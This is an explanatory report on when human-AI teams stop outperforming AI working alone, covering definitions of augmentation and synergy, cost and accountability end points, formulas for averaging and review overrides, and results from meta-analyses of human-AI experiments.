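# When human-AI teams stop outperforming AI alone in research and engineering work

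## What it means for a human to stop adding value

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems producing a single result together. A programmer who asks a language model for a function and then edits it works in such a team, as does a mathematician who repairs a proof that a model drafted. The team may do better than the AI system would have done alone, no better, or worse. As AI systems improve, a team can stop being worth having, and people who study chess, labour economics and AI safety have all tried to work out when that happens.

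In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on a podcast that software engineering is in a "centaur phase", in which engineers and AI together outperform either working alone, and that this phase may be "very brief". He compared it to chess. According to Slashdot's summary, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking a machine's moves could beat a lone machine or a lone person, but that machines alone now outperform such pairs. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, which is a reason to check his claim but not to dismiss it, and checking it requires more exact terms than "centaur".

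### Augmentation and synergy

Any test of a human-AI team involves three performances: the human alone, the AI alone (doing the whole task with no human input after the instructions), and the team. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared these in two ways. Human augmentation means the team does better than the human alone. Human-AI synergy, which many authors call "complementarity", means the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

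A team can easily have the first without the second, as in these invented scores:

| Who does the task | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 60 |
| AI alone | 80 |
| Team | 74 |

The team scores 14 points higher than the person alone, so there is augmentation, but 6 points lower than the AI alone, so there is no synergy. Anyone who cared only about the score would let the AI work by itself. The 14-point gain is the AI's 20-point lead over the person minus the 6 points lost by involving the person. Someone who measures only the person alone and the team can't separate these two effects.

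Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the same definition into symbols for yes-or-no judgements such as diagnoses. Let X be the truth, H the person's unaided judgement, A the AI's judgement and F the final decision. Synergy requires both

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

Human augmentation means that the team outperforms the human alone. AI augmentation means that the team outperforms the AI alone, so the person has improved on the machine. The crossover is the point at which the team no longer does better than the AI alone on a stated measure. Human augmentation can continue past the crossover, because a person who accepts most of a superior AI's answers will keep doing better than they did unaided for as long as the AI stays superior.

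A tie between the team and the AI alone also counts as a crossover. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that no team can strictly beat an AI that makes no errors. A person who defers to such an AI will match it. The paper also notes that synergy is a purely relative standard, so a very unskilled person and a very inaccurate AI meet it if they do less badly together than either does alone. Whether a team achieves synergy therefore doesn't show whether its work is good.

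Synergy does occur. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which is the evidence for synergy. The paper's "AI Synergy" benchmark instead measures the gain over the human alone, 24 percentage points for GPT-4o, which is augmentation in the terms above.

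### Why "AI plus human works" usually means augmentation

Most experiments on human-AI teams don't test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect published experiments on people working with generative AI. The collection had 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences between two conditions) comparing a team with the human alone, but only 171 of them, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. In those cases, teams on average performed worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

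There are respectable reasons for leaving out the comparison with AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) grant that augmentation is sensible to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A hospital that will not let software diagnose patients unsupervised wants to know whether its doctors improve with the software, and the AI's solo score may seem irrelevant. But the result can mislead people outside that setting. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that most people who hear that a combination works assume it beats either part, because otherwise one would just use the better part.

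Company figures also lack a comparison with AI working alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That compares engineers who have AI with engineers who had less of it or none. It is good evidence that the tools changed how much code people produce, though it doesn't show whether the code is eight times as useful. It also comes with no estimate of how much code AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) would have shipped without the engineers.

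*AutoAnalysis* also reports that teams outperformed humans alone by a wide margin when the AI alone was stronger than the human, but not when the human was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways, though we would also expect it from the arithmetic in the table. A large improvement over unaided people may therefore mostly reflect how good the AI is, and it could appear in the very tasks where people make the team perform worse than the AI alone.

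### Three different end points

Even if someone runs the AI alone and announces that humans no longer add value in some line of work, that claim could mean any of three things.

A human may stop adding value in the sense that the team's result is no better than the AI's alone. This is the crossover defined above, and we can call it the output end point.

It could mean that the team's result is still better than the AI's alone, but not by enough to justify the person's time, pay and delay, a point this report calls the cost end point. The standard definition of synergy doesn't capture this. Ferrario and colleagues object that it ignores both the size of a team's gain and the resources needed to obtain it, so a negligible improvement that took hours of attention counts the same as a large one that took little. If T and A are the scores of the team and the AI alone, b is what one extra point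 is worth and c is what the person costs, including the person is worthwhile only while b × (T − A) is greater than c. When the gap T − A closes gradually, the inequality fails before the gap reaches zero, so the cost end point tends to come before the team stops outperforming the AI. It comes much earlier where an extra point is worth little, and only slightly earlier where points are worth a lot because an error would be ruinous.

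Or the announcement could mean that the team can remove the person with no loss of safety or accountability. This end point can come before or after the others. A designer may improve the look of an internal dashboard even though nobody would be less safe without the designer. An inspector may add nothing to the average quality of a product and still be the only person with the authority to halt production. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists both tacit experimental understanding and moral responsibility among the respects in which human scientists remain superior to machines. A better machine could match the experimental understanding, which shows up in the results, but the results don't capture responsibility for an experiment that hurts someone.

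A hypothetical engineering case shows how much the three can differ. An agent writes 1,000 changes a month to a bank's payment software, and engineers review every one. Review costs $100 per change in pay and waiting, or $100,000 a month, and a fault that reaches customers costs an average of $8,000 to fix. In the first year, 40 faults a month would reach customers without review, compared with 15 with it. Preventing those 25 faults saves $200,000 a month, so the bank is right to pay for review.

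By the third year the agent has improved, and would let through 10 faults alone, compared with 4 with review. The team is still clearly ahead, but preventing those six faults saves $48,000, less than half of what the review costs, so the team has reached the cost end point. It reaches the output end point three years later, in the sixth year, when 3 faults get through with or without review because the changes reviewers request introduce about as many faults as the reviewers catch.

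The bank may still have to keep the reviewers. Its regulator may want a named person to approve any change to the ledger. The $8,000 is also an average over ordinary faults, so it doesn't cover the rare change that empties customers' accounts, or one that an attacker has tricked the agent into writing. Those may be the changes the bank most wants people to check. The bank can remove the reviewers once something else catches such changes at least as reliably and someone else answers for the failures, which could happen in the tenth year or never.

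Reviewing AI-written code takes measurable time and effort. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output, which they attribute to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The reviewing was not necessarily wasted, since the extra revisions could mean that reviewers were catching faults the agents had introduced. None of these measures shows what would have happened if the firms had shipped the agents' code unreviewed.

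### A crossover needs a task, a measure, a budget and a date

The claim that AI has overtaken human-AI teams in programming can't be checked until it specifies a task, a dataset and a protocol. Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity for one of each, where the protocol is the set of rules by which the person consults the AI and combines its answer with their own. The result may change if any of the three changes. For example, the same engineer might add nothing when fixing a well-described bug but a great deal when deciding which of two features a customer needs.

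Whether a person adds value also depends on the measure. A person who checks every answer may make the team more accurate than the AI alone, but slower. Averages can also mislead, because a team that does better than the AI over a whole dataset may do worse on some group of cases within it.

People comparing a human-AI team with AI alone tend to forget the budget. An engineer who spends an hour with an agent, at $100 for the hour and $5 for computing, may well beat the same agent working alone on $5. But the whole $105 could instead go to the agent, which could then make many attempts, test them and keep the best. A team can beat the AI when both spend the same amount on computing, yet lose when both spend the same amount in total. Readers can't tell which comparison a report made if it leaves out the budget.

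Riedl and Weidmann used answers that Chang and colleagues had published in 2025. The models in that data were GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024 and far behind the models of late 2026. The synergy they found with GPT-4o is specific to that model and those questions. A model that answered nearly all of the questions correctly would leave a human partner almost no room to help. However, a better protocol, or people with more practice, could let a team outperform AI alone again for a while.

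### Human, mixed and AI periods

If each task has its own crossover, there will be many crossovers, spread over years. *Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post based mostly on ideas from Jan Kulveit, a researcher with the ACS research group, builds a rough history from this idea. Each field starts in a human period, when people clearly outperform AI systems, which help a little at most. If the two become comparable but have different strengths, a mixed or "cyborg" period follows, in which teams beat both unaided people and unaided AI. In an AI period, AI systems do about as well as the teams, and the human contribution is between negligible and negative. As of 2023, the post placed alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) in the human period, programming and trading in the mixed period, and chess and Go in the AI period.

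In the post's account, global supply chains have been in a mixed period for decades, while other fields might pass through theirs very quickly or skip it, and some might never reach an AI period. It is also unclear how large a "field" should be, and according to the post, parts of the same field may move at different speeds.

A comment on *Cyborg Periods* distinguishes the periods by how one would best spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, all of it goes to people. In the mixed period, people and AI each get a share, and would still get one even if their price changed about tenfold. In the AI period, all of it goes to AI, and moving the last dollar to a person would make the result worse. Because the test is about spending, a project can be in the AI period even if a person working for free would still improve the result. In the discussion of chess under the post, one participant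 accepts this, guessing that extra hardware could make up for whatever a human adds to a chess engine and counting that as the AI period for most practical purposes.

The same comment leaves open the case of people who tell a capable, well-behaved AI what they want and whether they like what they got. The definition of "AI alone" partly settles this case. The AI is still working alone when someone states their wishes at the outset, since those count as instructions, but someone who changes the direction of the work after seeing a half-finished design is part of the team.

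Programming was in the mixed period in the 2023 post, and Amodei put it there again in 2026. Both are judgements that don't rest on a measurement of teams against AI alone. His comparison with chess concerns strength of play, which is the output end point, and chess has one task, an agreed score and a clock. On the same podcast he warned that disruption of entry-level white-collar work is "happening over low single-digit numbers of years". That forecast depends on what employers will pay for. A firm could stop hiring junior engineers even while a junior engineer with an AI still wrote slightly better code than the AI alone.

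## When a weaker human can still improve a stronger AI's answers

A person who is less accurate than an AI system can still improve its answers if the two make sufficiently different mistakes. How different the mistakes must be depends on how the team combines the two judgements. We can calculate this for a team that averages the person's and the AI's numerical estimates, and for a team in which the person reviews the AI's answers and overrides some of them.

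### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a person and an AI each estimate how many days a software project will take. Neither is biased, so over many projects their errors average out to zero. The AI's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of s_A, and the person's have a larger spread, s_H. The correlation between their errors is r, which is 1 if they always err together and in proportion, and 0 if there is no such tendency. The team gives the person's estimate a weight w between 0 and 1, and the AI's estimate the remaining 1 − w. The variance of the team's error, which is the square of its spread, is

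V(w) = w²s_H² + (1 − w)²s_A² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_A·s_H.

At w = 0 the team is just the AI, and V = s_A². To see whether a little human input would help, take the slope of V at that point, which is 2s_A(r·s_H − s_A). The slope is negative only if

r < s_A/s_H.

V is a U-shaped curve in w. If it already slopes upwards at w = 0, it keeps rising, and every positive weight on the person makes the estimate worse. So the person can help if r is below s_A/s_H, and otherwise can't. Bates and Granger derived the underlying result for pairs of forecasts in 1969. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate it and give the best weight and the variance that results:

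w* = (s_A² − r·s_A·s_H) / (s_A² + s_H² − 2r·s_A·s_H)

V* = s_A²·s_H²·(1 − r²) / (s_A² + s_H² − 2r·s_A·s_H).

Suppose a person copies the AI's estimate and adds random error of their own. The correlation between their errors and the AI's is then exactly the threshold, s_A/s_H, and the best weight on their estimate is zero because it adds no information to the AI's. A useful partner's errors must be less correlated with the AI's than that.

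In the table, the AI's spread is 1 and the correlation is 0.2. A variance below 1 means the team does better than the AI alone.

| Person's spread | Best weight on the person | Variance with the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.997 | 4.65 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.00 | 7.00 |

A person whose errors are twice as large as the AI's can cut the error variance by about 9%, but only if the team gives the person's answer roughly a seventh of the weight. A weight above 29%, twice the best weight, makes the team worse than the AI alone, and weighting the two answers equally raises the variance by 45%. When the person's errors are four times as large, the best gain is about 0.3%, which would be hard to detect.

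Averaging forecasts with equal weights is nonetheless common advice. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and finds that simple averages are hard to beat, because forecasters have to estimate the best weights from limited data and often get them wrong. That advice suits forecasters of similar skill. If the person's and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.2, equal weights help only while the spread of the person's errors is less than about 1.5 times the AI's. Between 1.5 and 5 times, the person's answer can still improve the AI's, but only if the team knows how much less weight to give it.

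Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, derives the same condition geometrically. On the whole, the person's answers have to differ from the AI's in the direction that corrects its error. If the AI's estimate for a project is too high, the person's should tend to be lower, even if it is so low that it is further from the truth than the AI's.

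How often this happens depends on where the two estimates come from. Wang and colleagues point out that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters usually draw on overlapping information and use similar methods. If a language model is trained on engineers' writing, its estimates may be too optimistic about deadlines, as the engineers' are. Showing the person the AI's estimate first is also likely to raise r, because it makes them more like the noisy copyist.

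The derivation ruled out negative weights, which matters when r is above s_A/s_H, because the best weight on the person is then below zero. With spreads of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, it is minus one third. If the AI says 10 days and the person says 16, the best estimate is 8 days, because both have probably overshot and the person has overshot further. In theory this lowers the variance from the AI's 1 to 0.8, so a person's answer can be informative even when it should get no positive weight. Radchenko and colleagues warn that small errors in estimating the spreads and the correlation can change such weights greatly, and forecasters usually set them to zero. It would also be strange to say that someone contributes to a team that moves away from whatever they suggest.

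### Reviewing and overriding

In technical work, a person often reads the AI's answer and decides whether to keep it, since two versions of a function or two proofs can't sensibly be averaged. Replacing the AI's answer is an override, and replacing a correct answer is a false override.

Let a be the share of its answers that the AI gets right. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong answers, and spoils a share f of the right ones by rejecting them for something wrong. The team's accuracy is

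T = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The change from the AI's own accuracy is (1 − a)c − af, the errors corrected minus the right answers spoiled. It falls to zero when

a* = c/(c + f).

For a reviewer who corrects half of all errors and makes 5% of right answers wrong, a* is about 91%. The table shows the results when this reviewer checks 2,000 answers from each of four AI systems.

| AI alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team |
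|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 86% |
| 91% | 90 | 91 | 91% |
| 95% | 50 | 95 | 92.75% |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 94.55% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but the benefit turns into harm because a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. To keep helping, the reviewer must make false overrides rarer as the AI improves. The break-even condition is equivalent to a/(1 − a) < c/f, where a/(1 − a) is the AI's odds of being right. An AI that is 99% accurate has odds of 99 to 1, so a reviewer who catches half its errors must spoil fewer than about 0.5% of its right answers to help. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit is about 0.05%.

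These formulas don't include the person's own accuracy at the task. Someone who could never have written a proof may still find a gap in it and get it repaired. If a reviewer overrides the AI only when they can demonstrate a fault, for instance by running the program and watching it crash, their f is close to zero and their a* is close to 100%.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) counted the wrong answers corrected and the correct answers spoiled by overrides, with AI systems in both roles. They gave three open models 150 competition mathematics questions, took each model's most frequent answer out of 16 attempts, and overrode it when enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. When a less accurate model made the further attempts, overrides spoiled more answers than they corrected at the two looser thresholds (five or six of the eight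 agreeing) and corrected more than they spoiled at the two stricter ones. The net changes ranged from −1.19 to +0.52 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. When the original model instead wrote programs to compute the answer, and six of the eight had to agree, overrides corrected 2.59 answers per 100 and spoiled none. Changing the method of checking therefore helped these models more than checking with a weaker model, although the experiment doesn't show that running the code caused the improvement.

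They also found that when the majority answer was wrong, the right one appeared among the 16 attempts only 43% of the time. That limits c for anyone who only chooses among the AI's suggestions. A reviewer who can work out a new answer isn't bound by this limit, but can also introduce new mistakes.

The value c/(c + f) is also what accuracy approaches when the same kind of review is repeated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* for language models that repeatedly revise their own answers. In the example above, an AI that starts at 80% goes to 86%, then 88.7%, and approaches 91%. One that starts at 95% falls to 92.75%, then 91.7%, and approaches the same limit. Yang and colleagues varied the starting accuracy and found that the final accuracy converged to the same value. The models were of the GPT-4 Turbo generation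 or smaller, and no people took part, so the results support the arithmetic but don't show what c and f are for human reviewers.

A reviewer who lowers the AI's accuracy by checking every answer may still raise it by checking only some of them. Suppose the 95% accurate AI flags 200 of its 2,000 answers as doubtful, and only 120 of those are right. Reviewing everything lowers the total from 1,900 right answers to 1,855. If the same reviewer checks only the flagged answers, they correct 40 and spoil 6, and the total rises to 1,934, or 96.7%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves the equivalent condition for handing cases over to a person entirely: accuracy rises only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases. However, questions that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the person, so c may be lower and f higher on the flagged answers.

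The review formula can also account for cost. If a review costs k and a wrong answer costs L, review is worth paying for only while (1 − a)c − af is greater than k/L, which means that a must be below (c − k/L)/(c + f). For a $20 review and a $1,000 error, the limit in the example falls from 91% to 87%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for single entries on financial documents. Review pays only if the AI's chance of being right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review. A firm should therefore not use one confidence threshold for every entry, since a wrong account number may cost far more than a misspelt street.

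### Why the break-even point moves

So far c and f have stayed fixed while the AI improved, which is unlikely in practice. A better AI no longer makes the mistakes that were easy to spot, so the remaining ones tend to look more like correct answers. If c falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while f stays at 0.05, the break-even point drops from 91% to 80%. A company that measured c at 0.5 when its AI was 80% accurate would expect its reviewers to raise a 90% accurate AI to 90.5%. If c has since fallen to 0.2, they would instead lower it to 87.5%.

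*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers some evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to fix. Weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, which the paper attributes to stronger models making "deeper" errors. But each model corrected its own errors, so the difference could come from the correctors rather than the errors. Given this, and because all the models are old, the result is at best a hint about human reviewers.

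The false override rate could rise too, because an AI that is much better than its reviewer will sometimes be right for reasons the reviewer can't follow. For example, a correct but unfamiliar step in a proof can look just like a mistake.

Effort also affects c. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written financial drafts and could look up lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the prompt truthfully stated how often drafts were wrong, the reviewer made about 1.5 fewer lookups each time the error rate halved. This may be reasonable, since careful checking has less benefit when there are fewer errors to find. But c can then fall because the AI has improved, even if each error is as easy to catch as before.

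Human reviewers also struggle with rare errors. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research showing that people detect a rare signal less well as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), verifying very accurate output can therefore become more expensive, and earlier work by Bastani and Cachon shows that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated supervisors run out of time if AI multiplies the work they have to check.

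Loss of alertness has a different effect from subtler errors. A bored reviewer approves more of everything, so both f and c fall. If both halve, a* stays the same because it depends only on their ratio, but the reviewer's effect halves. At 80% accuracy the gain shrinks from 6 points to 3, and at 95% the loss shrinks from 2.25 points to about 1.1. If the reviewer approves every answer, the team performs the same as the AI alone.

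### What the theorems prove

Teams usually don't know r, c or f in advance. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that for yes-or-no questions, essentially no rule for combining two judgements, such as following whoever is more confident, is safe to use without knowing these values.

The theorem applies when each participant states a probability and is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases to which someone gives a 70% chance turn out to be true. A rule turns the stated probabilities into a yes or a no, and the same probabilities always give the same answer. A rule is called reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *worst* participant in every possible setting, which is a very low bar. The theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same participant, except possibly where another participant is completely certain.

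Confidence can mislead even when both the human and the AI are calibrated, as an invented example shows. An engineer and an AI each estimate the chance that a code change is safe, for 200 changes. In the first hundred, the engineer says 90% every time, and 90 of the changes are safe. The AI says 20% for ten of them, and two of those are safe. It says about 98% for the other ninety, and 88 of those are safe. Both are calibrated, and they disagree about whether a change is safe only for the ten. On those, the engineer is more confident (90% sure of "safe", against the AI's 80% for "unsafe") but usually wrong. In the second hundred, the roles are reversed.

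| Correct judgements | Engineer | AI | Team that follows the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 changes | 90 | 96 | 90 |
| Second 100 changes | 96 | 90 | 90 |
| All 200 | 186 | 186 | 180 |

The team does worse than either member. Averaging the probabilities fails the same way because the average of 90% and 20% is 55%, which still counts as "safe". The engineer's 90% is accurate across all the changes they rate at 90%, but not across the subset where the AI disagrees. The general proof has the same structure. It constructs a setting for each participant in which the rule does worse than that participant, then combines the settings.

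The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that calibrated confidence can't guarantee that a team will beat its members, not that teams rarely do. Peng and colleagues identify other ways to get that guarantee. One is independence, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, where a majority vote is more accurate than any single juror if each is right more often than not and they err independently. Another is data on how the participants' judgements relate to each other and to the truth, which r, c and f summarise. The exception for certainty also suggests a division of labour, in which one party makes all the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. In the review formula, such a reviewer has f = 0. The guarantee requires the reviewer to be certain of each override, so being 95% sure isn't enough.

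*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) models confidence as a noisy signal with a bell-shaped distribution. It argues that when the correlation between the human's and the AI's errors exceeds a critical value, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. In 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, pairs below the predicted threshold gained 4.2% in accuracy on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

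The pattern in those data is more persuasive than the paper's threshold, whose formula is exact only for parties who do little better than guessing. For two parties who are each 80% accurate, the formula gives a critical correlation of 3.2, which is impossible, while the paper's plain-language explanation gives 0.8. A limit below 1 for equally accurate parties is also hard to reconcile with the averaging formula. When the two parties' errors have equal spreads, that formula puts the threshold at exactly 1, so averaging helps at any lower correlation. It would be unwise to rule out a human-AI team in engineering because its error correlation exceeded the paper's figure.

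Campagner and colleagues, whose definition of synergy the previous section used, assume neither calibration nor bell curves. They consider the case where the AI is more accurate than the person and the team keeps any answer on which the two agree. Synergy then occurs if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than they are wrong, which is the break-even condition (1 − a)c > af in words. This is because the team differs from the AI only where the person overrides it, and for a yes-or-no question each override either fixes an error or creates one. The condition is certainly true, but it can't be used to predict whether a given person's overrides will meet it.

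Their seven clinical datasets show how this works with real reviewers. In a study of knee scans with simulated AI advice, radiologists corrected about 66% of the AI's errors but rejected about 20% of its right answers. That gives a break-even point of 77%. The AI was above it, at 80%, so review lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%. In a study of bowel endoscopy with a real AI tool, reviewers corrected about 42% of errors and rejected about 5.5% of right answers, for a break-even point of 88%. The AI was well below that, and review raised accuracy from 73% to 80%. The radiologists were much better at catching errors than the endoscopy reviewers, but they were also nearly four times as likely to reject a right answer.

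In none of the seven studies did a weaker human improve a stronger AI's answers. In the four where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the team did worse than the AI. In the three where the team beat both, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts from the knee study suggest that clinicians lost accuracy by overriding the AI too often. Clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 202 times and gave it up only 21 times, but they also kept a wrong answer 238 times when the AI was right. Weaker partners can do better than this, as people did with GPT-4o in Riedl and Weidmann's data, and controlled experiments show more fully how often they do.

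Results also depend on what the team has to beat. Ferrario compares teams with an imaginary judge who picks the better of the two answers in every case, and shows that no team that only chooses between those answers can beat the judge. This is true almost by definition, and such a team can still outperform both of its members on average. The limit also doesn't apply to teams that produce a new answer better than either original, as two colleagues may do when they talk through a design. Guo and colleagues' limits don't apply in that case either.

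### Private information and the choice of question

One reason a weaker judge can have good values of r, c and f, which the formulas take as given, is that the person knows something the AI doesn't. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it, however good the formula is in general. Likewise, an engineer who knows that a customer will shut down a server on Friday can reject a plan that depends on it, with almost no risk of a false override.

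An advantage of this kind lasts only while the person alone has the information. If the engineer mentions the server in the instructions, the AI working alone can take it into account, and the engineer's review no longer adds anything on that point. The person then has an advantage only in knowledge that people don't think to write down, can't easily put into words, or learn after the work has begun. Ferrario and colleagues describe differences in capability as another possible source of complementarity. These differences can disappear when a new model comes out, but not when someone writes a longer prompt.

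The formulas also assume that somebody has already chosen the question. Ferrario explicitly assumes that everyone predicts the same target on the same data. Suppose an AI is 99% accurate at predicting which of two database designs will run faster, and no engineer can improve on its predictions. An engineer could still save the project months of work by noticing that the customer's data would fit in a spreadsheet, but neither c nor f would measure this contribution. If the engineer notices this before writing the instructions, the AI still counts as working alone.

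## What controlled experiments found about human-AI teams

Only experiments can show whether people correct more of an AI's answers than they spoil. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments that measured the person, the AI and the team on the same task. On average, the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126, that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis contains 370 effect sizes.

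### The average loss

The experiments scored performance in different units, such as the percentage of correct answers, the size of an error or a quality rating. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of how much individual participants differ:

g = J × (M_team − M_baseline) / s.

M_team is the team's average score, M_baseline is the average score of whatever the team is compared with, and s is the standard deviation of scores across participants. J is a factor just below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate standardised differences. If teams average 70% on a task, the AI alone scores 73%, and s is 10 points, then g is about −0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

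Synergy is measured against the person or the AI working alone, whichever does better. Teams did worse than that baseline on average, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which would be a loss of 2.3 points on the task just described. They did better than the person alone, with a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), so the typical experiment found augmentation without synergy.

| Comparisons | Effect sizes | Team against better partner | Team against person | Team against AI |
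|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Decisions | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Published 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| Published 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Published 2022 | 130 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Published 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

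(A separate statistical model produced each column, which is why figures that ought to be identical, such as the 0.46 and 0.40 where the person was better, differ a little.)

In the top row, teams seem to beat both people and AI yet lose to the better of the two, because the better partner was the AI in some experiments and the person in others. The 0.30 advantage over AI is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. The meta-analysis therefore shows an advantage for AI alone only in the two thirds of comparisons where the AI was already better than the person. In those comparisons, which are the ones that matter for the crossover, involving the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

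Teams also outperformed the *worse* partner by 1.14 on average. Someone who doesn't know whether the person or the AI is better at a task might therefore sensibly use both, accepting slightly worse results than the better one would get alone to avoid relying on the worse one. This reason for using a team disappears once somebody has measured the two separately.

One experiment in the collection, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, used the same design, interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks. Participants saw each item with the AI's prediction and, in some cases, a description of how accurate the AI was on items of that type. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%. When the task was to classify bird images, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of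 the time and the team 90%.

Since the AI made 27 errors per 100 items in both tasks, the difference must come from what people did with its answers. On the birds, the team made 10 errors per 100, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's. On the hotel reviews, the team made 31, four more than the AI alone. People judging reviews alone did little better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, suggests a general explanation, which is that a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits both tasks well.

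The average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will perform, because results vary widely. The standard deviation of the underlying effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss, and sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation between results. In decision tasks scored for accuracy, the team did better in 140 of 315 comparisons.

### Does the result still hold?

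Every AI system in these experiments dates from before the middle of 2023, and many were simple statistical models. Teams using such models lost an average of 0.59 standard deviations, while teams using deep learning lost only 0.02. The average loss also shrank over time, from about half a standard deviation in 2020 and 2021 to a level indistinguishable from zero in 2022 and 2023. These results may suggest that better AI makes for better teams.

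The table suggests a simpler explanation for the trend, which is that the later experiments used tasks at which AI was less dominant. In the 2020 experiments, teams did better than people but slightly worse than the AI, so the AI must typically have been well ahead of the people. In 2022, teams outperformed the AI by more than they outperformed people, so people must typically have been slightly ahead of the AI. This subtraction is rough because the columns pool different measures. Vaccaro and colleagues think that researchers may have paid more attention to designing studies that elicit synergy. Under either explanation, the trend gives no reason to expect synergy once AI is far ahead of people on the task. *AutoAnalysis*, the later collection of experiments with generative AI, again found that teams on average did worse than the better partner.

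The gain in creative tasks has the same weakness. Only 34 effect sizes, 9% of the total, came from tasks with an open-ended result such as a text or an image. Their average of 0.19 could be zero (the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48), although the difference from decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something needs both insight, which people supply, and a lot of routine filling-in, which AI does well. Teams may also have gained because the person was the stronger partner. In these experiments teams beat the AI by 1.07 and people by only 0.52, so people were, on average, better than the AI at creating things. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic of the experiments separately, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Language models write far better now than they did in early 2023, and if the second explanation is right,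 much of the gain will have disappeared.

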